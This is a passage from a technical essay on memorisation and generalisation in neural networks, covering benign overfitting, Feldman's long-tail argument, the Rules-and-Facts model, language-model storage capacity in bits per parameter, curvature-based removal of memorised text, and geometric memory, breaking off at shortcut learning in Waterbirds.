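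With 20 wrong targets, $u$ is 0.59, compared with 0.99 if there were none. This is also the prediction for a new example, so the wrong targets weaken that prediction but leave its sign right. Even 49 wrong targets would leave the sign right. Each wrong target flips the answer only for its own example.

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new inputs about as well as possible, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes this as distorting the function only near the memorised points, whereas ordinary overfitting distorts the whole function.

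The linear model gets this result easily because every example has a feature that no other example shares. Inputs on a line have no such features. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training input. It fits the training set perfectly, but it gets 20% of new inputs wrong however much data it has, because each wrong label determines the predictions for the stretch of line around it. A majority vote among the 15 nearest inputs would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time (away from any boundary between classes), but it would not fit the wrong labels.

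Inputs with many dimensions are closer to the first case, since two random inputs have little in common. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) proves that gradient descent can train a neural network to zero loss on partly corrupted labels while its test error stays close to the best achievable. But according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such results for neural networks need inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples. That paper finds that overfitting does harm when the data's dimension is fixed.

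Ordinary image classifiers seem to fall in between. In the random-label experiment, test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the labels, so the damage spread. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that random labels in CIFAR-10 make benign overfitting fail, and that widening the network, with nothing else changed, reduces the harm.

Benign overfitting explains why storing wrong labels may do little harm, but it doesn't show that storing them helps. Feldman points out that in the settings where researchers have proved that benign overfitting occurs, some other method does at least as well without fitting the noise. Yet the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels.

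### When storing a rare example lowers the error

Feldman's explanation is that real data have a *long tail*, meaning that a large share of examples belong to rare kinds. A training set of bird photographs, for instance, may have only one picture of a given species in a given pose. If a model can't work out that picture's label from the other pictures, it has to store the label to get similar pictures right later.

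A small example based on one in Feldman's paper shows why a learner should store even labels that turn out to be useless. Suppose the inputs fall into groups. Each group has one correct label, yes or no, which gives no information about any other group's label. Half of the data comes from 500 groups that each make up one in a thousand inputs. The other half comes from 500,000 groups that each make up one in a million. The training set has 1,000 examples.

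About 684 groups will appear exactly once. Roughly 184 of these *singletons* come from the larger groups, so their labels will be useful again. The other 500 come from groups so rare that they will probably never appear again. With only one example from each group, the learner can't distinguish the two kinds. The table assumes that the learner guesses whenever it has no stored label.

| Labels the learner stores | Training error | Test error |
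|---|---|---|
| Groups seen at least twice | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| Those and the 184 useful singletons | 25.0% | 34.2% |
| All groups in the training set | 0% | 34.2% |

The second option would need information that the learner doesn't have. The third gives practically the same test error without that information, but it stores 500 labels that have almost no effect. It also has the largest gap between training and test error, 34 points compared with 9 for the first option. Keeping this gap small, as classical theory suggests, would therefore mean choosing the option with the worst test error.

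In general, the cost of getting a singleton wrong is the average frequency of the groups that singletons come from. If $g$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group and $n$ the number of examples, this is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g^2(1-g)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[g(1-g)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the best possible value by at least $\tau_1$ for every singleton it gets wrong. In the small case, $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027. Guessing gets about 342 of the 684 singletons wrong, which accounts for the 9.2 extra points of test error in the first row.

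Skipping singletons raises the error substantially only if groups with frequencies around $1/n$ make up a good share of the data. If every group were either very common or extremely rare, almost all singletons would be useless, and skipping them would barely raise the error. Feldman also works through a *Zipf distribution*, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. In a ten-class problem, a learner that guessed on them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

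The argument still applies when some labels are wrong. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a singleton's label is still right with probability 0.9, so storing it is the best bet. The expected increase in error from not fitting it is 0.8 times what it would be if all labels were correct, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When a group has many examples, a wrong label can be detected by comparing it with the others, and storing it doesn't help and may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can make a model worse when the noise rate is high.

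This argument assumes that a group's label can't be inferred from other groups. If a rule connected the groups, the learner wouldn't need to store anything. The argument therefore applies only to the labels a learner still can't infer after finding all the rules it can, and we can't tell from the theory how many such labels real data contains.

### Looking for the tail in ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tried to measure memorisation. The memorisation score compares a model trained with an example to one trained without it. Computing it separately for each of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 2,000 ImageNet networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. Each picture was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from that of about 600, so the same runs gave a score for every picture.

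About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had a score of at least 0.3. On visual inspection, they were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts. Removing them from the training set reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% reduced it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled, but the difference was less than one point.

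More specifically, the theory predicts that single training pictures matter for single test pictures. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test pictures, only one training picture had such an effect. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike.

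These pairs are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence that it accounts for much of a network's accuracy. If each pair added only the minimum of 15 points on one picture, together they would add about half a point of test accuracy. The real figure must be higher, because many effects exceed the minimum and the count leaves out weaker ones. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, memorisation played a much smaller role.

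Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation can limit the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%, so those networks must have memorised many labels too. I find this reply convincing, because a gap of more than 20 points between training and test accuracy is a measure of memorisation.

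Feldman also cites results on *differential privacy*, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can change the model. On photographed house numbers, models trained privately reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Private models tend to make their errors on unusual examples, which fits the theory. But these methods also add noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

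Memorising examples may help a model with more than just similar inputs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model that has stored several rare features separately can also do better on new combinations of them.

### Storing details that have nothing to do with the task

Feldman's argument requires a model to store labels, which take a few bits each, but language models sometimes store whole passages, including phone numbers that don't help predict other text. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks on which any learner with nearly optimal accuracy has to store such details.

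In one of these tasks, each input is a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes some of the features, and coin tosses decide the rest. The learner has to name the cluster of a new input. With only one example from a cluster, it can't tell the fixed features from the random ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and each cluster fixes 200. Two inputs from the same cluster agree on about 600 features, while unrelated inputs agree on about 500, give or take 16. A model that stored whole examples would rarely confuse the two cases. If it kept only 100 features per example to save space, a true match would agree on about 60 of them, but about one unrelated example in 35 would agree on at least that many. With 500 other clusters in memory, about 14 would match that well by chance. Shortening the stored examples therefore makes the model less accurate,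 even though 800 of the 1,000 features in each are irrelevant.

With more data, the learner no longer needs to store these details. The probability that a random feature has the same value in ten examples from one cluster is only 1 in 512, so after ten examples the learner can discard nearly all of the 800 irrelevant features. The remaining features form a short description of the cluster, which is a rule.

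Brown and colleagues state the general result in terms of *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Let $X$ be a training set of $n$ examples with $d$ bits each, $M$ the trained model and $P$ the exact source of the data. For any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible,

$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$$

So even someone who already knew everything about the source of the data would learn a fixed fraction of the training set's $nd$ bits from the model. This result holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model. For a second task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the model must provably contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples. This stronger result is a conjecture for the cluster task.

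These tasks are deliberately artificial. The proofs assume that the clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this work and also concludes that learners need to memorise when the inputs have many yes-or-no features and only one training example is relevant. According to the survey on long-tailed data, it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. If they do apply, methods that compress a model or protect privacy will lose accuracy first on rare groups, whose details are often the most sensitive.

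### Scoring a model on rules and facts

In both theories, storing an example is useful because similar inputs turn up later, but some facts don't help with any other input. Learning the capital of France doesn't help a model predict the capital of Peru, yet people expect it to answer both questions correctly.

The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues scores a learner on this kind of recall as well as on the rule. (The idea came from a conversation that Zdeborová had with ChatGPT in 2025, in which the chatbot first attributed a similar model to a paper that doesn't exist.) Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. A hidden list of weights $w_\star$ defines the rule, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels ignore it:

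$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ by coin toss} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The learner gets $n$ labelled examples without being told which of them are facts. The *rule error* is the share of new inputs on which it doesn't follow the rule. The *fact error* is the share of randomly labelled training inputs for which it doesn't return the training label. Guessing gives an error of 50% on both. A model that follows the rule perfectly also has a fact error of 50%, because random labels match the rule half the time.

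A linear model has one weight for each of the $d$ input numbers, and it computes the rule with those same weights. It can fit a fact only by shifting them, which changes its answers everywhere else. With the square loss, it can store every fact only if there are no more examples than weights. When the two numbers are equal and there is no regularisation, its rule error is 50%, no better than guessing. (A similar peak appears in double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as models grow.)

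Farné and colleagues compare the linear model with kernel machines, which are equivalent to extremely wide networks with a random, fixed first layer. If $\rho$ is the overlap between two inputs, scaled so that an input has an overlap of 1 with itself, the kernel $K(\rho)$ gives their similarity and the prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, K(\rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the overlap of $x$ with training input $i$. Training sets the weights $a_i$, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the complexity of $f$.

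### What the two kernel parameters do

For random inputs with many dimensions, the errors depend on the kernel through only two numbers:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0) \qquad\qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

The first, $\mu_1$, is the slope of the kernel near zero overlap. Different inputs always have a small overlap, so $\mu_1$ measures how much they can contribute to a shared linear rule. The second is the extra similarity an input has only with itself.

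The simplest kernel with both parts is $K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\rho + \mu_\star^2\rho^2$. In 3,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.018, which squared is about 0.0003, so the second term is almost zero for two different inputs but equals $\mu_\star^2$ for an input paired with itself. This term gives each training example its own adjustment, like the individual weights $v_i$ in the linear model with 100 examples, while $\mu_1$ corresponds to the shared weight $u$.

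With the square loss, a short calculation gives the size of this adjustment. Let $r(x_i)$ be the linear part of the prediction for training input $i$. The trained weights satisfy

$$y_i - r(x_i) = (\mu_\star^2 + \lambda)\, a_i$$

The private term adds $\mu_\star^2 a_i$ to the prediction at $x_i$ and almost nothing elsewhere. The model therefore stores a share $\mu_\star^2/(\mu_\star^2+\lambda)$ of whatever the linear part leaves unexplained. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), that share is 1, so every kernel with $\mu_\star > 0$ can reach a fact error of zero. A linear model has $\mu_\star = 0$ and stores none of the unexplained part.

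On new inputs, only the linear part matters, and it depends on the ratio $(\mu_\star^2 + \lambda)/\mu_1^2$. The capacity to store exceptions thus acts like a penalty on the rule part, because it absorbs errors that would otherwise change the shared weights. Extra capacity eases the conflict because the model can store the facts without the rule part having to fit them.

The penalty that gives the lowest rule error is

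$$\lambda_{\text{opt}} = c\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

or zero if this difference is negative. The first term is the total amount of smoothing that the rule part needs, and the kernel already supplies $\mu_\star^2$ of it. For the ReLU kernel, which corresponds to units that output zero for negative inputs, $\mu_1^2 = 0.25$ and $\mu_\star^2 \approx 0.091$. With 10% facts, $c$ is

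$$\frac{3.1416}{2 \times 0.81} - 1 \approx 0.939$$

so the rule part needs $0.25 \times 0.939 \approx 0.235$. Subtracting 0.091 leaves $\lambda_{\text{opt}} \approx 0.144$. At that setting the model stores $0.091/0.235$, or 39%, of each unexplained remainder. This is enough to recall most facts but not all of them, so the best rule-learner gives up some recall.

The next table shows the equations' results for training data with 10% facts and 2.22 examples per input dimension. The erf kernel corresponds to units with an S-shaped response.

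| Kernel | Rule error, no penalty | Fact error, no penalty | Best penalty | Rule error, best penalty | Fact error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.9% | 19.6% | 0.94 | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Erf | 22.1% | 0% | 0.36 | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU | 21.2% | 0% | 0.14 | 20.8% | 1.3% |

With ReLU, perfect recall raises the rule error by only 0.4 points. It would not raise the error at all for a kernel with $\mu_1^2/\mu_\star^2 \approx 1.06$, because the kernel's private term would provide exactly the smoothing that the rule part needs. The ratio for ReLU is 2.75. A kernel with a ratio below 1.06 stores all the facts even at its best setting, but it learns the rule less well.

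Most of the remaining 20.8% comes from the small amount of data. The *Bayes-optimal* learner, which is given the process that generates the data but not the hidden weights or which labels are facts, still has a rule error of 20.1%. Kernels trained with the hinge loss, which stops penalising an answer once it is correct by a large enough margin, come closer, with best rule errors of 20.9% for the linear model, 20.7% for erf and 20.3% for ReLU. But with this loss, no kernel reaches both its lowest rule error and perfect recall at the same setting.

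With more data, the rule error of the square-loss kernels becomes a larger multiple of the Bayes-optimal error. The kernels' error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n/d}$ and the Bayes-optimal error in proportion to $d/n$. At 100 examples per dimension, the leading terms give about 3.1% for the kernels and 0.7% for the optimum. Numerical results suggest that the hinge loss has the same slow rate. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and also memorise the facts.

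### Are the facts just label noise?

To the learner, the facts are the same as noisy labels. Each fact's label is set by a coin toss, which contradicts the rule half the time, so a training set with 10% facts looks exactly like one in which someone has flipped 5% of the rule's labels at random. Farné and colleagues accept this objection. If rule error were the only score, their model would be a standard problem of learning from noisy labels.

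Scoring recall changes which learner is best. On rule error alone, the three kernels in the table tie at 20.8% when each uses its best penalty, and adding a private term doesn't help. Once recall counts, the same three models range from 1.3% to 24.4%. The best penalty also depends on the goal. For ReLU, it is 0.144 for learning the rule but close to zero for recalling every fact.

A wrong label and a true exception look the same in the training data, so telling them apart takes outside information, such as knowing that *went* is correct English and that a dog labelled "airplane" is a mistake. Repetition in the data can sometimes help, because true exceptions tend to recur, which also makes them more efficient to store than to leave unexplained. In the Rules-and-Facts model, however, every fact appears only once.

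The recall test is also narrow. It repeats an exact training input, so a model can pass by changing its answer for that input alone. Someone asking about France will rarely use the wording of the training text. The setup therefore tests whether a network can store exceptions alongside a rule, but not whether it can use the stored facts in other contexts.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

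To test the theory on real pictures, Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. The rule was that cats had the label +1 and dogs had −1. Cars made up 20% of the training pictures, and each had a random label that the model had to memorise.

A kernel machine trained to classify pictures of cats and dogs showed the same conflict as in the theory. Its *bandwidth* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the best bandwidth for classifying new pictures was different with and without a penalty. However, two kernels with the same $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ had different errors on these pictures, although their errors should be identical in the theory, so those two numbers are not enough to describe a kernel on structured data.

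The second experiment used networks that learn their own features. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks with two and four layers on 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 of cars. Both networks had about 2.7 million parameters and used no weight decay. The researchers then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with penalties ranging from zero to infinity.

With random, untrained features in the two-layer network, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs made the model mislabel a substantial share of the cars. Trained two-layer features improved both scores but did not completely remove the conflict. With trained four-layer features, the model with the lowest test error still labelled every car correctly.

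The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the theoretical one in two ways. In the theory, nothing about an input shows whether it is a fact, whereas here all the facts are cars, so a network can learn to separate cars from animals and then store the car labels where they don't affect the rule. The networks had also fitted the random labels before the last layer was refitted, so the frozen features could already contain them. Feldman and Zhang found evidence that memorisation happens in the features. When they retrained only the last layer on features from a fully trained network, their method failed to detect the memorised examples, apparently because the features already contained the labels. A penalty on the last layer may therefore do little to remove the memorised labels.

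Farné and colleagues also applied the penalty to all parameters during training, which avoids the second problem. The deeper networks again kept every car label while their test error improved. But several of these runs reached their time limit before the loss settled, and the researchers treat them only as a rough check. The experiments also don't show that depth is responsible, because the four-layer network differed from the two-layer one in its normalisation and the size of its last layer as well.

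## How much do language models memorise, and when do they turn to general patterns?

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for every parameter. It can't have stored all that text, but language models reproduce some passages word for word. To find out how much a model stores, researchers have to separate stored text from text the model could have predicted without storing it.

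### Subtracting what a model could have predicted

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the trained model with a *reference model*, which represents the general patterns in the data. Since a text $x$ with probability $p(x)$ takes $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to encode, the stored information is the number of bits that the trained model saves:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\left(p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

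If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has stored 70 bits about it. If the trained model needs more bits than the reference model, the score is 0. Suppose a training text contains a question asking for $2^{100}$ and the 31-digit answer. A trained model that produces the answer may have calculated it. A reference model that can do the calculation would also need almost no bits to encode the answer, so the score would be close to 0.

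For real text, the measured amount of memorisation depends on the choice of reference model, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. Random data remove this problem. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A model that has stored nothing about these sequences needs at least 11 bits to encode each token, or 704 bits per sequence. Any saving on the training sequences must therefore come from storage.

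### How many bits fit in a parameter

The capacity measurements come from Transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 500,000 to 1.5 billion for its models. The researchers trained models of each size on increasingly large random datasets. The models stored small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. With ten times as many sequences, that would leave about 70 bits for each.

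Models of different sizes could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model would hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes, but this extrapolates to a model 75 times larger than any whose capacity was measured. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store training data.

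Other experiments give lower figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width. This need not contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter, because each entity had its own row in the network's table of *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), so the table grew with the number of facts.

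In the largest test, 49,920 facts contained about 700,000 bits, and the network had 4,617 parameters outside the table. If those parameters held all the facts, each would need to store about 150 bits, far more than a 32-bit number can, so most of the information must have been in the table. Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets when they count every parameter, including those in the table.

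Memorisation also depends on the amount of training. Allen-Zhu and Li, cited by Basareh and colleagues, measured 2 bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. In Song and Ye's modular-arithmetic experiments, which did not train for maximum storage, models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter when memorising random labels. All these numbers are lower bounds, since models might store more with better training.

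Training settings can also determine whether a network uses a rule to save space. Basareh and colleagues built datasets with symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling) or two-step relations (the mother of a parent is a grandmother). A network that learns the rule can derive some of these facts instead of storing them. When the researchers tuned many settings, including weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, they could fit these datasets into narrower networks than random facts required. The networks needed the same width as for random facts when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, which suggests that they were storing facts they could have derived.

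### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with sequences of web text, after removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, the models stored more in total until they approached their capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about each sequence, and their loss on new text began to fall. The change came at around 100,000 sequences, depending on model size.

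Recitation also fell as datasets grew. With very small datasets, the models could continue every training text correctly from its first 32 tokens. With the largest, they continued training texts correctly about as often as texts they had never seen, so nearly all the successes came from general prediction. Morris and colleagues call the change "grokking", but it appears when they compare datasets of different sizes, not within one training run. Part of the fall in measured storage comes from the method, which scores a text 0 if a large reference model predicts it better than the trained model does. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts typical sentences worse than the reference model, so those sentences score 0.

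The loss on new text rose before it fell, and it peaked when the dataset was about as large as the model's capacity. This is a form of *double descent*, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2019 for models of increasing size. With a fixed training set, test error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit every example, and then falls again. Classical theory predicts everything but the second fall. A similar curve appears when the model stays the same and the dataset grows.

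A model with one weight shows the cause. Suppose it predicts $wx$ and has one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a label that is 0.3 too high. To fit that label exactly, $w$ has to be 3 too high, and the prediction for a new input of 1 is then wrong by 3. There are two ways to reduce the damage:

- *More data.* With a second example that has an input of 1 and a correct label, the best fit makes $w$ only about 0.03 too high, and the model no longer fits the wrong label.
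- *More weights.* If the original example has a second feature with value 1, the smallest change that fits its label makes the first weight 0.03 too high and the second 0.3 too high.

Test error peaks when a linear model has as many weights as training examples. Only one setting of the weights then fits the data exactly, and those weights may have to be very large to fit the noise. With more weights, many settings fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

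For a linear model with 100 weights, this calculation can be exact. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise in the labels has variance 0.2. The expected squared error on a new input, not counting the noise in its own label, is

$$1 - \frac{n}{100} + \frac{0.2\,n}{99-n} \quad (n < 99) \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{n-101} \quad (n > 101)$$

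| Training examples | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 2.10 |
| 98 | 19.62 |
| 110 | 2.22 |
| 150 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

The model does three times worse with 90 examples than with 50. Weight decay can lower this peak in error by limiting how far the weights grow to fit noise.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this makes it generalise. That may explain the results with real text, but it can't be the whole cause of double descent, because the peak in test loss also appeared with random strings, which have no patterns to share. With random strings, the later fall in test loss can only mean that the model's predictions for new strings became less confidently wrong. When the model grows instead of the dataset, the second fall comes where the model has capacity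 to spare. Running out of capacity can therefore push a model towards general patterns, but models also learn them without that pressure, as the image networks in the random-label experiment did.

### Repetition, rarity and model size

If a language model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could store an average of about 0.002 bits for each token of its training text. The passages that such models can reproduce word for word must therefore take up far more than an equal share of the model's capacity.

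Repetition is one reason models memorise text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured its effect by inserting up to 256 copies each of book passages, invented biographies and exam questions into training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

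Memorisation was weaker on nearly all tasks when the same number of copies appeared in the larger dataset, so the absolute number of copies isn't enough to predict what a model stores. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorised at the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter was memorised better than text spread over the whole run. Later training seems to overwrite stored text unless that text keeps appearing. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much verbatim memorisation in the model Pythia-1B happens early in training. These findings can both be true if the text that stays memorised is repeated later in training.

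When the format changes, a model can have trouble using what it stored from exact copies. Wei and colleagues inserted some multiple-choice questions from a reasoning test into the training data, then tested the model on a fill-in-the-blank version. Its accuracy fell as the number of copies increased. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered details of the biographies from a name alone more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. But paraphrased exam questions did not help the model answer the originals.

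Larger language models reproduce more of their training text word for word. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 models from six families 32-token sequences of training text and checked whether they produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Within families, the share of sequences the models continued exactly rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Differences between families were much larger, up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained only on computer code, reproduced nearly 10% of the sequences. In several families, code and other highly structured text made up most of what the models reproduced, though the share of ordinary prose grew with model size.

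Two papers report different effects of rarity on memorisation, but they measure different things. Chen and colleagues find that recited sequences tend to contain more common tokens than other sequences. Common phrases are easier to predict and more likely to recur, and both properties help a model pass a recitation test. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and subtracted what the reference model could predict, which leaves the texts that general patterns explain least well. They find that the texts with the rarest words are the most memorised. One of their models, trained on a mostly English dataset, could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from a single token.

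Models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in their training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. In the 16 models used for the main analysis, model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. According to their fitted formula, making a model ten times larger improves its references about as much as having 1,600 times as many papers on the topic.

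The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models thus seem to recall rarer items in the long tail, where, by Feldman's argument, storing single examples is most useful. But Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, and the models differed in more than size, so the study can't show that frequency or size caused the differences.

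### Removing stored text from the weights

If stored text and general skills use different parts of the weights, we should be able to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with the language model OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They looked at *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

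For a single memorised text, some directions in weight space have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them is enough to stop the model reciting the text correctly. But these directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction matters for all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, and another matters for only one text, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Low average curvature can therefore identify directions that matter for only a few texts.

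Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from three of the model's 32 layers. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept.

| Ability | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

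Editing the model reduced its accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy hardly changed on the largest city of a country, but it fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues' method finds directions that the model uses for few texts, whether those directions hold stored answers or a narrow rule. They acknowledge that a precise mechanism used only for arithmetic would also have low average curvature. The damage to the model's mathematics therefore doesn't show that it had memorised the answers to its sums.

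The table doesn't show that the edit also made the 7-billion-parameter model worse at predicting ordinary text, to about the level of the unedited 1-billion-parameter version. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest directions in the weight matrices without measuring curvature, suppressed recitation about as well.

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of the mislabelled training pictures their random label. After the edit, it gave only 3.5% their random label and 66.5% their true label. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a rule that gave the right label for most of the mislabelled pictures, but the memorised random labels had been overriding it.

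### Facts stored as a map

By memorising facts, a model can also learn relations that were never in its training data. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had models memorise a network of points in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The points had arbitrary names, so no rule could predict which were neighbours, and the models had to store every pair of neighbours. For 75% of the paths, the models also learned to name the first point when given the last. The test was to do the same for the remaining paths, which the models had seen only as separate pairs of neighbours.

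A model that used a lookup table of neighbours would have to trace the path back one step at a time, for up to ten steps. Like parity, this should be very hard to learn from the final answer alone, because training doesn't reward a partly correct chain of steps. Yet the models reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths in networks of up to 50,000 points.

The explanation lies in the embeddings. If $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of point $u$, there are two simple ways to score whether $u$ and $v$ are neighbours:

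$$\text{lookup:}\quad \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric:}\quad \Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v)$$

In the lookup version, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix $W$ holds the list of pairs. In the geometric version, the embeddings form a kind of map, with neighbours close together. Neighbours of neighbours are then fairly close too, so all the points on a path form a cluster. To find the first point on a path, the model only has to pick whichever neighbour of the central point is closest to the path's last point.

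Both versions fit the training pairs, and the usual pressures on training don't obviously favour the map:

| Possible reason for the map | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training rewards finding paths | The map also forms when the model trains only on pairs of neighbours |
| The model has no room for a lookup table | In small tests, the same networks could fit the pairs with fixed, arbitrary embeddings |
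| A lookup table takes longer to learn | In a small test, the lookup table took 2 steps and the map about 100 |
| The map is simpler | A lookup table needs at most about twice as many bits or twice the squared norm, and sometimes no more than the map |

A twofold difference in norm could still matter, since a smaller advantage might be enough to move a grokking network from one solution to another. But the map also forms without weight decay, so the difference in norm can't fully explain why it forms.

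Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain the map using a two-layer network that has no matrix $W$. Its embeddings settle on the strongest patterns in the table of neighbours, which also describe long-range structure. If following links for one step multiplies one pattern by 2 and another by 1, the first is 1,024 times as strong after ten steps. This shows where the long-range information comes from, but not why deeper networks, which could use a lookup table, still form a map.

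The evidence so far comes from artificial networks of points. A lookup table is still a good description of how models store unrelated facts, but when facts are connected, testing whether the model has stored each one would miss what it can work out by combining them. A model might also wrongly report links between things that are merely close together on the map, and changing one fact could disturb others nearby.

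## When is the simpler rule the wrong one?

A simple rule that fits the training data can be badly wrong on inputs from a different source. A well-known example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The background is therefore a *shortcut*, a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere.

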